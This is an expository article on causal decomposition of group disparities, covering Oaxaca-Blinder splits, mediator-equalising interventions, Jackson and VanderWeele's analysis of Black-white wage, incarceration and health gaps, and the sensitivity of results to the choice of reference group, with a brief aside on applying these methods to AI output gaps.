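# Splitting group gaps by equalising mediators, and whether the method can explain differences in AI outputs between user groups

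## Group gaps, mediators and how a gap is split

A group gap, or disparity, is the difference between two groups in the average of some outcome, such as wages for women and men or exam marks for pupils from rich and poor homes. For about seventy years, demographers, economists and epidemiologists have worked on splitting such gaps into a part associated with a measurable difference between the groups and a part that is not. The measurable difference is in a mediator, a variable that differs between the groups, affects the outcome and could, at least hypothetically, be changed. For example, if one group has less schooling than another, and schooling raises pay, then schooling is a mediator and presumably accounts for some of the wage gap.

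This example uses invented numbers. Group 0 is the better-paid group and the reference group, which means its schooling is the standard.

| | Share with a degree | Hourly wage with a degree | Hourly wage without | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 50% | $30 | $20 | $25 |
| Group 1 | 25% | $26 | $18 | $20 |

The gap is $5. Group 1 has fewer graduates and earns less at each level of schooling. Both differences contribute to the gap, and the task is to divide the $5 between them.

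### The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for splitting the difference between two populations' rates into one component for the difference in composition and another for the difference in rates within each category. She built on standardisation, in which demographers applied each population's age-specific death rates to one common age structure so that an older population would not appear to have higher mortality only because of its age. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression version for wages.

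The regression version fits a separate line for each group, with intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$, relating wages $Y$ to the mediator $M$. Because a fitted line passes through the averages, the gap in average wages splits exactly:

$$\bar Y_0-\bar Y_1=\underbrace{\beta_1(\bar M_0-\bar M_1)}_{\text{explained}}+\underbrace{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)+(\beta_0-\beta_1)\bar M_0}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

In the invented example, $M$ is 1 for a graduate and 0 for anyone else. A degree adds $8 to the wage in group 1, and the groups' shares of graduates differ by 25 percentage points, so the explained part is $2 and the unexplained part is $3. Using group 0's premium of $10 instead would make the explained and unexplained parts $2.50 each, and averaging the two groups' premiums, as Kitagawa does, would make them $2.25 and $2.75. The split therefore depends on which premium is chosen as the standard.

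Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, clarified how close Kitagawa's 1955 method is to the 1973 Oaxaca-Blinder method. The two coincide when the outcome is a yes-or-no variable, the explanatory variables are sets of categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Outside those conditions Kitagawa's method does not apply. The joint name remains in use, though Oaxaca and Sierminska object when authors use it loosely. Kitagawa's method has the practical advantage of needing only the proportions in each category, not individual records.

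The straight line is dispensable. Write $f_g(m)$ for the average outcome in group $g$ among people with mediator value $m$, and $p_g(m)$ for the share of group $g$ with that value. Then

$$\bar Y_0-\bar Y_1=\underbrace{\sum_m f_1(m)\,[p_0(m)-p_1(m)]}_{\text{different mediator distributions}}+\underbrace{\sum_m [f_0(m)-f_1(m)]\,p_0(m)}_{\text{different outcomes at the same mediator value}}$$

This is arithmetic and holds for any $f$. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) give the example of two hospitals with different death rates. One hospital may receive healthier patients (a difference in distributions) or treat the same patients better (a difference in outcomes given the patient).

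An analyst with many mediators usually wants a figure for each one, and machine learning offers several ways to break a complicated prediction function into additive pieces, one per feature or combination of features. Quintero and colleagues' main result is that two common ones, functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects, fail even on very simple examples. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ in both populations, and the populations differ only in the average of $x_1$, which is 0 in one and $\mu$ in the other. The whole gap then comes from the distribution of $x_1$. But functional ANOVA centres each piece on the population's own average, so the piece for $x_1$ is $x_1$ in one population and $x_1-\mu$ in the other, and the comparison wrongly counts $-\mu$ as a difference in how the outcome depends on $x_1$. A constant of $+\mu$ cancels the error in the total. The two-part split is therefore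 still correct even though the feature-by-feature account is wrong, which is a good reason to trust the two-part split more than a list of separate contributions.

### Equalising the mediator

So far, the split only describes the gap. Saying that the gap would shrink by $2 if the groups had the same schooling is a stronger claim, because nobody has observed that situation. Opacic's *Disparity Analysis* calls the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder approach descriptive and contrasts it with a prescriptive approach, which estimates how a gap would change under a hypothetical intervention on something that can be manipulated.

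The intervention here is to give each member of group 1 a schooling value drawn at random from group 0's distribution, and to leave group 0 alone. That is what equalising a mediator means. To estimate the result in the simplest case, take group 1's average wage at each level of schooling and weight it by group 0's shares:

$$\bar Y_1^{*}=\sum_m f_1(m)\,p_0(m)=0.5\times 26+0.5\times 18=22$$

Group 1's average rises from $20 to $22, and this $2 increase is the disparity reduction. Group 0's actual average is still $3 higher, which is the residual disparity. Shen, Visoki and colleagues (2024) define the two quantities this way in *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions*, which studies a gap in suicidal thoughts between sexual minority and heterosexual adolescents, with parental support as the mediator. They found only a modest disparity reduction.

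The figures match the regression split above because equalising a mediator can amount to a causal Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) shows under which conditions this holds, using wages and test scores. In the causal version, $f_1(m)$ must be what members of group 1 would earn if someone gave them schooling $m$, rather than what those who already have that schooling earn.

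This procedure does not change anyone's race or gender. The epidemiologists VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, wanted this feature so that they could interpret regressions that include race causally without imagining an intervention that alters race itself. The gap between the groups is treated as an observed difference, and only the mediator needs to have a causal effect.

Mediation analysis, an older causal method for studying intermediate variables, instead starts with the effect of group membership on the outcome and divides that effect in two. The natural direct effect is the change in a person's outcome from switching group while the mediator stays at the value it would have had without the switch. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the group is held fixed and the mediator moves from the value it would take under one group to the value it would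 take under the other. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2022) explain that a study of heart health would require, for each Black woman, the level of education she would have reached had she been born a white man, which they reasonably call "somewhat strange". Didden (2024), in *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework*, points out that such quantities combine what would happen to one person in two incompatible worlds, so no experiment could observe them. Identifying them requires an assumption about how outcomes in one world relate to mediators in the other. The assumption fails when group membership affects something, such as childhood poverty, that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome, which is usually the case in research on disparities.

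Equalising avoids this because it works with group-level distributions. It also retains the quantity people usually care about. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, observe that an income gap between the children of rich and poor parents is concerning whether parental income or something correlated with it caused the gap.

Didden reports a criticism from the mediation literature that an indirect effect computed from random draws can differ from zero even if the mediator transmits no effect in any single person. A disparity reduction is therefore best read as a forecast of how an intervention would change the averages, not as a measure of a causal pathway inside individuals.

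Yu and Elwert add a second complication, which is that random draws do two things at once. They equalise how common degrees are, and they also reshuffle who in group 1 holds one. Let $\tau$ be the gain a person would get from a degree and $D$ an indicator for having one. The disparity reduction is then

$$E_1(\tau)\,[E_0(D)-E_1(D)]-\mathrm{Cov}_1(D,\tau)$$

where the subscript marks the group over which the average or covariance runs. If the people in group 1 who hold degrees are those who gain most from them, the covariance is positive, and a random reallocation wastes some of that good matching. The formula can give a reduction other than zero even when both groups have exactly the same share of graduates. Yu and Elwert's remedy is a finer split, with separate components for how common the treatment is, how large its average effect is, and how well each group's members sort into it. The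 invented wage example escapes the problem only by assumption: if nothing else influences both schooling and wages, graduates cannot be people with unusually large gains.

### Two conditions

That assumption is the first of two on which the causal reading rests. There must be no unmeasured common causes of the mediator and the outcome. Suppose family wealth both lengthens schooling and opens the door to well-paid jobs. Part of the $8 graduate premium in group 1 is then really a return to wealth, and handing out degrees would not deliver it. If the data include family wealth, $x$, the analyst can compare people with equal wealth and then average over group 1's own distribution of it, as Park and colleagues do for childhood circumstances:

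$$\bar Y_1^{*}=\sum_{x,m} f_1(m,x)\,p_1(x)\,p_0(m)$$

Group 1 receives mediator values from group 0 but keeps its own family background. Shen and colleagues note that the condition therefore has to hold only within group 1, because only group 1 receives new values. No dataset can confirm that it does, so both teams built sensitivity analyses, which estimate how strong an omitted common cause would have to be to overturn a result. In the study of adolescents, Shen and colleagues found that a fairly weak one could overturn the modest benefit of parental support.

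The other condition is overlap. Every value of the mediator found in group 0, here each level of schooling, must also occur in group 1. Otherwise there is no way to learn what group 1 would earn at that level. The $22 is also the average for group 1 when each graduate counts twice (0.50 divided by 0.25) and each non-graduate counts two-thirds of a time (0.50 divided by 0.75). If only one person in a thousand in group 1 had a degree, each graduate would count five hundred times, and the estimate would depend heavily on a few people. With no graduates at all, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. A regression would still give an estimate, but only by extending a line into a region without data. When the analyst also adjusts for background, overlap must hold among people with the same background, which is much harder to satisfy.

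### What a residual contains

The unexplained part of a gap can reflect more than discrimination. Oaxaca's 1973 paper treated the part of the wage gap due to different coefficients as an estimate of discrimination against women, and many readers still interpret the unexplained part that way. In *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, the unexplained part covers the different association between characteristics and health in each group "plus the contribution of unobserved factors". If group 1 attended worse schools, a year of schooling would teach its members less and raise their wages less, and the unexplained part would include this shortfall even if every employer paid strictly for skill. The size of the unexplained part also depends on which mediators are included. Didden estimated that giving women and men in West Germany the same distribution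 of ten mediators, among them full-time employment and work experience, could remove up to 86% of the gap in log hourly wages.

A small residual does not rule out discrimination either. At the US National Institutes of Health, which fund biomedical research, expert panels discuss only about half of the proposals they receive. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals*, applied VanderWeele and Robinson's approach to submissions from 2014 to 2016. Panels discussed 56.4% of the proposals from white applicants and 43.9% of those from Black applicants. Equalising career stage, type of degree and the funding level of the applicant's institution barely changed the gap. Equalising reviewers' preliminary scores reduced it to about 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −2.7 to 2.9. But those reviewers could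 see the applicants' names, so any bias in their scoring would be counted in the disparity reduction, and a search for discrimination in the residual would miss it. Prakash and colleagues therefore recommend investigating what causes the gap in scores.

A deployed AI system, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, can also give two groups of users different results on average, and the groups' inputs differ in topic, wording and language. An analyst might be able to find which of these features produce the gap by treating them as mediators and equalising them. This is hard with text, because the same features often reveal which group the writer belongs to.

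## Wages and test scores: four ways to equalise a mediator

Wages are a fairly easy case for this method. A test score is a single number, and although group averages differ, plenty of Black and white men have the same score. *Racial Inequality in the 21st Century* (Fryer, 2010) uses such scores to explain gaps in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a large sample of Americans since 1979. In their early forties, the Black men in the survey earned 39.4% less than white men of the same age. Among men with the same score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers arithmetic, mathematics and verbal skills, the difference was 10.9%. Derek Neal and William Johnson reported much the same in 1996, using wages from about fifteen years before those in Fryer's study. The men took the test in their teens, so employers can hardly have influenced the scores. Fryer left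 out everyone born before 1962, because they were at least 18 when tested and might already have been working.

Fryer concluded that discrimination explains less of American racial inequality than it did in the 20th century, and that the main task now is to close the gap in skills at school. He conceded in a footnote that this requires "an important leap of faith", because he had shown only that achievement and later outcomes are correlated.

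His regressions include age and the test score but nothing about the men's families. Nearly half of the Black men came from poor households, compared with a tenth of the white men. Childhood poverty could therefore cause both low scores and low wages. Jackson and VanderWeele reran the analysis with childhood circumstances included. They then had to decide what "equalising test scores" means when poor children score lower and Black children are more often poor.

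### The men, the measures and the causal diagram

The table shows averages for the men in the 1979 cohort. The test score is in standard deviations.

| | White men (1,010) | Black men (597) |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage, 2006 | $26.10 | $17.40 |
| Ever incarcerated | 7.4% | 22.1% |
| Test score | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Years of education | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Mother's highest school grade | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Household income, 1979 | $21,466 | $10,835 |
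| Household in poverty, 1979 | 9.6% | 48.7% |

The last three rows are the measures of childhood circumstances. The outcomes are wages, incarceration and physical health, as measured by a 12-question survey. Too few men were unemployed to give reliable estimates for unemployment.

The wage analysis uses the logarithm of the hourly wage, so a difference between groups corresponds to a ratio of their wages. The initial gap of −0.41 means that a typical Black man's wage was about 34% lower than a typical white man's. The gap is negative because Jackson and VanderWeele subtract the white average from the Black one. Fryer's 39.4% is probably a log difference of 0.394, which economists often read as a percentage.

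Their causal diagram has five main elements: history $H$, race $R$, childhood circumstances $X$, test scores $M$ and the adult outcome $Y$. History here means processes such as slavery and Jim Crow, the laws that enforced racial segregation. Four routes connect race to wages:

- $R\leftarrow H\rightarrow X\rightarrow Y$. Because of this history, Black children are more often born into poor families, and a poor childhood lowers wages whatever the test score.
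- $R\leftarrow H\rightarrow X\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y$. The same poverty lowers test scores, and low scores lower wages.
- $R\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y$. Schools treat Black pupils differently, for example by placing them in less demanding classes, which lowers their scores.
- $R\rightarrow Y$. This covers everything else, including discrimination by employers.

The two routes that start from $H$ are backdoor paths. Race and childhood poverty are associated because history produced both, and the diagram does not require a child's race to have caused the family's poverty.

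### Three regressions and four interventions

Jackson and VanderWeele fit three linear regressions. In these, $r=1$ for Black men and $r=0$ for white men, and $c$ stands for age and other background variables that the interventions do not change.

$$E[Y\mid r,c]=\phi_0+\phi_1 r+\phi_4 c$$

$$E[Y\mid r,c,x]=\gamma_0+\gamma_1 r+\gamma_4 c+\gamma_2 x$$

$$E[Y\mid r,c,x,m]=\theta_0+\theta_1 r+\theta_4 c+\theta_2 x+\theta_3 m$$

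The coefficient on $r$ is a racial gap in each case. For men of the same age it is $\phi_1$. For men who also had the same childhood circumstances it is $\gamma_1$, and for men who had the same test scores as well it is $\theta_1$. The 2017 manuscript gives these results for log wages, with standard errors in brackets:

| What Black men receive | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction | Routes still open |
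|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men's childhood circumstances | $\phi_1$ = −0.41 (0.04) | $\gamma_1$ = −0.30 (0.05) | 26% | $R\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y$ and $R\rightarrow Y$ |
| Test scores of white men with the same childhood circumstances | $\gamma_1$ = −0.30 (0.05) | $\theta_1$ = −0.11 (0.05) | 65% | Both routes from $H$, and $R\rightarrow Y$ |
| White men's childhood circumstances and test scores | $\phi_1$ = −0.41 (0.04) | $\theta_1$ = −0.11 (0.05) | 74% | $R\rightarrow Y$ |
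| White men's test scores only | $\phi_1$ = −0.41 (0.04) | −0.14 (0.10) | 66% | $R\leftarrow H\rightarrow X\rightarrow Y$ and $R\rightarrow Y$ |

The 65% in the second row is a share of the smaller gap (−0.30) between men who had similar childhoods, not of the full gap. Equalising scores this way would leave much of the full gap in place, because poor Black boys would receive the scores of poor white boys, which are also low.

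Suppose, for example, that poor white pupils average 40 marks and other white pupils 60, while poor Black pupils average 30 and other Black pupils 50. If a tenth of white pupils and half of Black pupils are poor, the overall averages are 58 and 40. If Black pupils scored the same as white pupils of the same poverty status, their average would rise to 50. The remaining gap of 8 marks is entirely due to the larger share of Black pupils who are poor.

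Mediation analysis, which the epidemiologist would normally use here, always compares Black and white people with similar childhoods. To isolate the effect of test scores, it must adjust for childhood circumstances, which removes the racial difference in those circumstances from the gap under study. Fryer's argument was instead about how far adult gaps would shrink if Black and white pupils left school with the same skills and their families stayed as they were, which is the comparison in the last row of the table.

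### Deriving the residual when only test scores change

After this intervention Black men have white men's average test score but their own average childhood circumstances. Putting both into the third regression gives their new average log wage:

$$\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2E[X\mid 1]+\theta_3E[M\mid 0]+\theta_4c$$

Here 1 and 0 stand for Black and white men, and every average is for men with the same $c$. White men's average is unchanged:

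$$\theta_0+\theta_2E[X\mid 0]+\theta_3E[M\mid 0]+\theta_4c$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the test scores and leaves

$$\theta_1+\theta_2\big(E[X\mid 1]-E[X\mid 0]\big)$$

The second regression provides the difference in childhood circumstances. Averaged over each group, it implies that $\phi_1=\gamma_1+\gamma_2(E[X\mid 1]-E[X\mid 0])$, so the difference equals $(\phi_1-\gamma_1)/\gamma_2$. The residual disparity is therefore

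$$\theta_1+\frac{\theta_2}{\gamma_2}(\phi_1-\gamma_1)$$

The term $\theta_1$ is the gap between men who are alike in both childhood circumstances and test scores. The difference $\phi_1-\gamma_1$ is the part of the gap that equalising childhood circumstances would remove. The slope $\gamma_2$ measures the whole effect of childhood circumstances on wages, and $\theta_2$ measures only the part that does not pass through test scores. The ratio $\theta_2/\gamma_2$ is therefore the share of the effect that an intervention on test scores cannot change.

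If childhood circumstances affect wages only through test scores, then $\theta_2=0$ and the residual is $\theta_1$, exactly as if childhood circumstances had been equal too. If none of their effect runs through test scores, then $\theta_2=\gamma_2$. The residual becomes $\theta_1+\phi_1-\gamma_1$, and the reduction is only $\gamma_1-\theta_1$, the same amount as in the comparison within similar childhoods. The general formula for the reduction lies between these cases:

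$$(\gamma_1-\theta_1)+\left(1-\frac{\theta_2}{\gamma_2}\right)(\phi_1-\gamma_1)$$

(The last line of the manuscript's appendix proof omits the "1 −", but the main text has the correct version.)

The reported −0.14 comes from a longer formula with three childhood measures, but the single-measure version gives a fair idea of the sizes. The residual is 0.03 larger than $\theta_1$, and $\phi_1-\gamma_1$ is −0.11, so between a quarter and a third of the effect of childhood circumstances on wages seems to bypass test scores. This is also why Fryer's result changed so little from the −0.13 gap that a regression with test scores and no childhood measures leaves in the same data.

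The estimate is imprecise, however. Its standard error is 0.10, so a 95% interval for the residual runs from about −0.34 to 0.06, which includes both a large remaining gap and none at all. The imprecision probably comes from the division, because a ratio of estimated slopes is unstable when its denominator is small, and the three-measure version contains several such ratios. Jackson and VanderWeele also list an equivalent formula that needs no division, $\theta_1+\alpha_1\theta_2$, in which $\alpha_1$ is the racial gap in childhood circumstances estimated directly.

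### The same intervention without straight lines

With test scores as $m$, childhood circumstances as $x$ and $c$ left out, the general version for test scores alone is the previous section's formula for a group that keeps its own background, $\sum_{x,m} f_1(m,x)\,p_0(m)\,p_1(x)$. If childhood circumstances change too, Black men's average becomes

$$\sum_{x,m} f_1(m,x)\,p_0(m\mid x)\,p_0(x)$$

In the formula for test scores alone, $p_0(m)$ does not depend on $x$, so Black boys from poor and comfortable homes are assigned scores from the same distribution. The intervention removes the link between family background and test scores among Black pupils but leaves it in place among white pupils. Jackson and VanderWeele acknowledge that this implies educational equity across class as well as race. Few school reforms would achieve that. Raising every Black pupil's score by the same amount would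 also close the average gap in scores, and in the linear model it would have the same effect on average wages. If an extra mark raised wages more for boys from poor homes, the two policies would have different results.

The two groups also overlap less than the regression output suggests. White men's average score is almost 1.3 standard deviations above Black men's, measured by the spread of Black men's scores, and the formula requires an estimate of what Black men from poor homes earn at high scores. The data contain few such men, so much of the estimate depends on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line. The main regressions also assume that test scores and a better-off childhood have the same relationship to wages for Black and white men. The appendix relaxes this assumption by using slopes specific to Black men, as the explained part of the Oaxaca-Blinder split in the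 previous section used group 1's slope.

### Why the reductions do not add up

Equalising childhood circumstances removes 0.11 of the gap and equalising test scores removes 0.27, but equalising both removes only 0.30. The two interventions overlap because each closes the route $R\leftarrow H\rightarrow X\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y$.

Analysts who use the Oaxaca-Blinder method often publish a table with one contribution per variable, which doesn't show how the contributions overlap. If the causal assumptions hold, the entry for test scores equals the reduction from equalising test scores alone. The entry for childhood circumstances, roughly 0.03 here, covers only the part of their effect that bypasses test scores. Treating it as the full benefit of equalising childhood circumstances would understate that benefit by a factor of three or four. Jackson and VanderWeele point out that this interpretation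 is correct only if none of the effect of childhood circumstances goes through test scores.

### Incarceration, health and years of education

The next table gives the gap that remains after different interventions in the 1979 cohort. The incarceration gap is an odds ratio, where 1 means no gap, and the health gap is in standard deviations.

| | Initial gap | Childhood circumstances equalised | Test scores equalised | Both equalised | Years of education equalised |
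|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log wages | −0.41 | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.11 | −0.30 |
| Incarceration | 3.54 | 2.39 | 1.86 | 1.49 | 3.22 |
| Physical health | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.11 |

For incarceration, equalising test scores removes 65% of the excess odds and equalising childhood circumstances removes 45%. These percentages are rough because the formulas for yes-or-no outcomes rely on the outcome being rare, and more than a fifth of the Black men had been incarcerated.

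Equalising test scores leaves a residual health gap of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no remaining gap and also with the original gap of −0.14. Jackson and VanderWeele therefore go too far when they conclude, taking the confidence intervals into account, that equalising childhood circumstances, test scores or both would remove the whole gap.

The results change considerably when total years of education replaces test scores. Equalising years of education alone would cut the wage gap by 27%, the excess odds of incarceration by 13% and the health gap by 16%. Jackson and VanderWeele suggest that this may be because Black and white men differ less in years of education than in test scores. This fits the averages, which differ by 0.7 years of education, roughly a third of a standard deviation, compared with a full standard deviation for test scores. But the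 two measures may also capture different things. Fryer cites a finding by Kevin Lang and Michael Manove that, among people with equal test scores, Black Americans have more schooling than white Americans. Adding years of schooling to a regression that already contains the test score therefore widens the wage gap. Years of education were also missing for a quarter of the men, which weakens these estimates further.

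The figures for incarceration show how badly the comparison within similar childhoods can mislead. Among men with similar childhoods, equalising years of education lowers the odds ratio only from 2.39 to 2.36. Comparing 2.36 with the original 3.53 in that analysis makes the effect of education look large, but almost all of that reduction comes from adjusting for childhood circumstances. Equalising years of education across all the men leaves an odds ratio of 3.22.

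Jackson and VanderWeele repeated the analysis on a younger cohort, first interviewed in 1997 at ages 12 to 16. Its members were in their twenties when the survey recorded their wages, and the initial gap was only −0.19. Equalising test scores alone reduced it to −0.13, a cut of 32%. For unemployment, which was common enough to study in this cohort, the odds ratio fell from 2.86 to 2.21. The finding that test scores account for two-thirds of the wage gap is therefore specific to the older men. Fryer suggests that the younger cohort's initial gap may be smaller because white men's wages rise faster with age, or because Black workers have made real gains.

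### Unmeasured confounding

Every intervention that changes test scores relies on the assumption that, among men of the same race, age and childhood circumstances, nothing else affects both test scores and wages. An intervention requires a similar assumption about childhood circumstances only if it changes them. Otherwise they serve only as controls, and it does not matter whether they cause higher wages.

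In the linear model, the reduction from equalising test scores is the slope $\theta_3$ multiplied by the racial gap in scores. A reduction of 0.27 and a gap of 1.03 standard deviations imply a slope of about 0.26, so a man who scores one standard deviation higher earns roughly 30% more. If half of that premium reflects advantages that the childhood measures miss, such as a parent's occupation or a good neighbourhood, equalising test scores would remove a third of the wage gap instead of two-thirds. Random error in the test scores would bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because it makes the slope too small.

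The childhood measures probably miss something. They describe the household in 1979, when the men were already teenagers, and income comes from a single year. Rothstein and Wozny (2012) argue that poor measurement of income has led researchers to understate how much family income contributes to the Black-white gap in test scores. An earlier study with many controls had left an unexplained gap of nearly 0.4 standard deviations at the end of third grade, when children are about nine. When Rothstein and Wozny added a family's long-run ("permanent") income, the unexplained gap fell below 0.15. This evidence concerns children's scores, not adult wages, but it suggests that three variables from one survey year describe a childhood incompletely, so two-thirds is probably too high an estimate of what test scores contribute.

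Common causes that arise later in childhood are a further difficulty. Suppose a school places a Black pupil in a less demanding class, and the placement lowers his test score and also closes off certain jobs. Placement, $l$, is then a common cause of scores and wages that race and childhood circumstances have themselves influenced. Jackson and VanderWeele warn against using either the three regressions or an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition in this situation, because the estimates may suffer from selection bias. Their alternative requires data on $l$:

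$$\sum_{x,m,l} f_1(m,x,l)\,p_1(l\mid x)\,p_0(m)\,p_1(x)$$

Black men keep their own childhoods and class placements, and only their test scores change. The published wage figures rest on the assumption that there is no variable like class placement. That assumption is hard to accept, since Jackson and VanderWeele themselves name class placement as one way race affects test scores.

### Could anyone assign a test score?

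Nobody can set a teenager's test score directly. Jackson and VanderWeele treat the score as a proxy for educational attainment, and the policies they mention include ending school budgets' dependence on local property taxes and giving more federal money to schools with many poor pupils. Fryer points to a handful of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, as proof that schools can raise the achievement of very poor children.

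A better school may raise test scores but also teach persistence or introduce pupils to useful people, so wages could rise by more than the regression predicts. Intensive coaching for the test might raise scores without raising wages. The disparity reduction of 66% is a forecast only for a policy that gives pupils whatever higher-scoring men of similar background already have. The much weaker results for years of education are a reason for caution, because governments know how to keep pupils in school longer.

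Even a reliable forecast would not settle how much discrimination matters, which was Fryer's original subject. The disparity reduction includes the effects of unequal treatment in schools, because that treatment is part of the route $R\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y$, just as it would include the effects of biased reviewers' scores in the study of research funding. The residual of −0.14 includes the effects of childhood poverty that bypass test scores, so it does not measure discrimination by employers. The debate remains open. In a review of the evidence on racial inequality in the labour market, Bayer, Charles and Derenoncourt (2025) revisit the view that prejudice has played a declining role since the civil rights era.

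## How the reference group and the adjustment variables change the residual

Jackson and VanderWeele equalised test scores by giving Black men the scores of white men. Giving white men the scores of Black men would also have equalised them, but in many datasets it leaves a different residual. Adjusting for different background variables also changes the residual in many datasets, and collecting more data doesn't determine which reference group or which variables to choose.

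### Which group's scores change

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Share with a high score | Outcome with a high score | Outcome with a low score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80% | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Group 1 | 40% | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The gap is 6. Suppose group 1 receives scores drawn from group 0's distribution, so that 80% of its members have a high score. Its average stays at 12, because a high score makes no difference to anyone in group 1. The disparity reduction is 0 and the residual is 6. If group 0 instead receives scores drawn from group 1's distribution, its average falls to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14. The disparity reduction is then 4 and the residual is 2.

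Both calculations are correct, but they describe different interventions. Raising group 1's scores should bring no benefit, while group 0 gains 4 from its better scores. There is no single answer here to how much of the gap is "due to" scores, because high scores benefit only group 0.

Yu and Elwert mention a compromise proposed by Lundberg, in which both groups receive draws from the combined population. If the groups are the same size, 60% of each would then have a high score. Group 0's average would fall to 16, and the residual would be 4. The same table therefore gives residuals of 6, 4 and 2.

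The term "reference group" can obscure which calculation an author has done. When group 1 receives group 0's scores, epidemiologists tend to call group 0 the reference because its scores are the standard, while economists call group 1 the reference because the calculation uses its outcomes. The choice of reference group doesn't matter if a high score has the same effect in both groups, as Jackson and VanderWeele assume in their main wage regressions.

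### When the conclusion reverses

The choice of reference group can also change the direction of the result. Suppose that high scorers in group 1 average 10.5 and low scorers average 13. The group's average is still 12, but giving it group 0's scores lowers that average to 11 and widens the gap from 6 to 7. Giving group 0 the scores of group 1 still narrows the gap by 4. An analyst using the second calculation would report that scores explain two-thirds of the gap, while one using the first would report that the gap would be larger if scores were equal.

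In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) searched for such reversals in the gap in hospital death rates between male and female intensive care patients. The explanatory variables were measurements at admission, such as heart rate and temperature. The researchers split the gap in both directions in each of 139 subsets of the patients, using five prediction models. These included XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables.

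| Model | Subsets where the explained or unexplained part changed sign | Of these, significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

The more flexible models had more reversals, so better prediction does not remove the problem.

In one of the two significant cases for linear regression, patients had a moderately raised heart rate, and men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. The regressions predict that women's death rate would have been 2.1 points higher if they had arrived with men's measurements, which suggests that men arrive in worse condition. But they also predict that men's death rate would have been 0.7 points higher with women's measurements, which suggests the opposite. The two predictions conflict because several measurements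 predict higher mortality among women and lower mortality among men.

This case is weaker than the word "significant" implies. The 0.7-point estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the 3.5-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table's counts therefore cannot be limited to conflicts in which both estimates are significant. The 139 subsets also come from a single dataset.

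Quintero and colleagues show mathematically that reversals can occur without sampling noise. They take the linear case and rescale each variable so that the groups' averages differ by exactly 1. The explained part is then the sum of the slopes from one group's regression or the other's. If all combinations of slopes within a range centred on zero are equally likely, each group's sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so the two sums have opposite signs in exactly half of all cases. For the unexplained part, the share of reversals is a quarter with one variable and approaches a half as the number of variables grows.

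Real slopes are not spread evenly like this. A risk factor that raises men's mortality usually raises women's too, and with linear regression the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets. The unexplained part cannot change sign if the group with the higher intercept also gains more from the measured variables. This condition held in 182 of 400 comparisons using US labour force data, but in none of the intensive care subsets. The theoretical figure of one half is therefore a poor guide to how often an analyst will see a sign change.

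They advise always reporting both directions, which many published studies do not do. This is good advice even when only one of the interventions is feasible, because a large difference between the two results means that the mediator works differently in the two groups, and that raising group 1's scores may achieve little until this changes.

### Allowable variables

Groups usually differ in other ways too, and an analyst must decide which of these differences to remove from the gap. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls a variable allowable if the differences it produces are fair. His example is a group of patients with high blood pressure. At the first visit a doctor decides whether to intensify treatment, which is the mediator. The outcome is whether blood pressure is still too high six months later, which is more common among Black patients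 than white patients. He sorts the other variables into three sets:

- **Outcome-allowable:** age and sex. The measured gap compares the groups as if they had the same mix of ages and sexes. Black patients tend to be younger, and blood pressure is harder to control in older people, so ignoring age would hide part of the gap.
- **Target-allowable:** blood pressure at the first visit and diabetes, as well as age and sex. Each Black patient receives a treatment decision drawn at random from white patients who match on these variables, because doctors ought to take them into account.
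- **Non-allowable:** education and private insurance. These affect neither the definition of the gap nor the random draw.

Non-allowable variables still matter for the estimate. If insured patients receive more treatment and also have better blood pressure for other reasons, a comparison that ignores insurance will exaggerate what treatment does. Write $a$ for the outcome-allowable variables, $b$ for those that are only target-allowable, $n$ for the non-allowable ones and $m$ for treatment. The average for Black patients after the intervention is

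$$\bar Y_1^{*}=\sum_{a,b,n,m} f_1(m,n,b,a)\,p_0(m\mid a,b)\,p_1(n\mid a,b)\,p_1(b\mid a)\,p(a)$$

Insurance is part of $n$ and appears in $f_1$, so the estimated effect of treatment comes from comparing patients with the same insurance. The hypothetical doctors ignore insurance when they decide whom to treat, because $p_0(m\mid a,b)$ does not include it.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Three-quarters of group 0 and a quarter of group 1 have private insurance. In both groups, doctors intensify treatment for 60% of insured patients and 20% of uninsured ones. Without intensified treatment, 50% of insured and 70% of uninsured patients would still have high blood pressure, and intensifying treatment lowers each figure by 20 percentage points. High blood pressure then persists in 45% of group 0 and 59% of group 1, a gap of 14 points.

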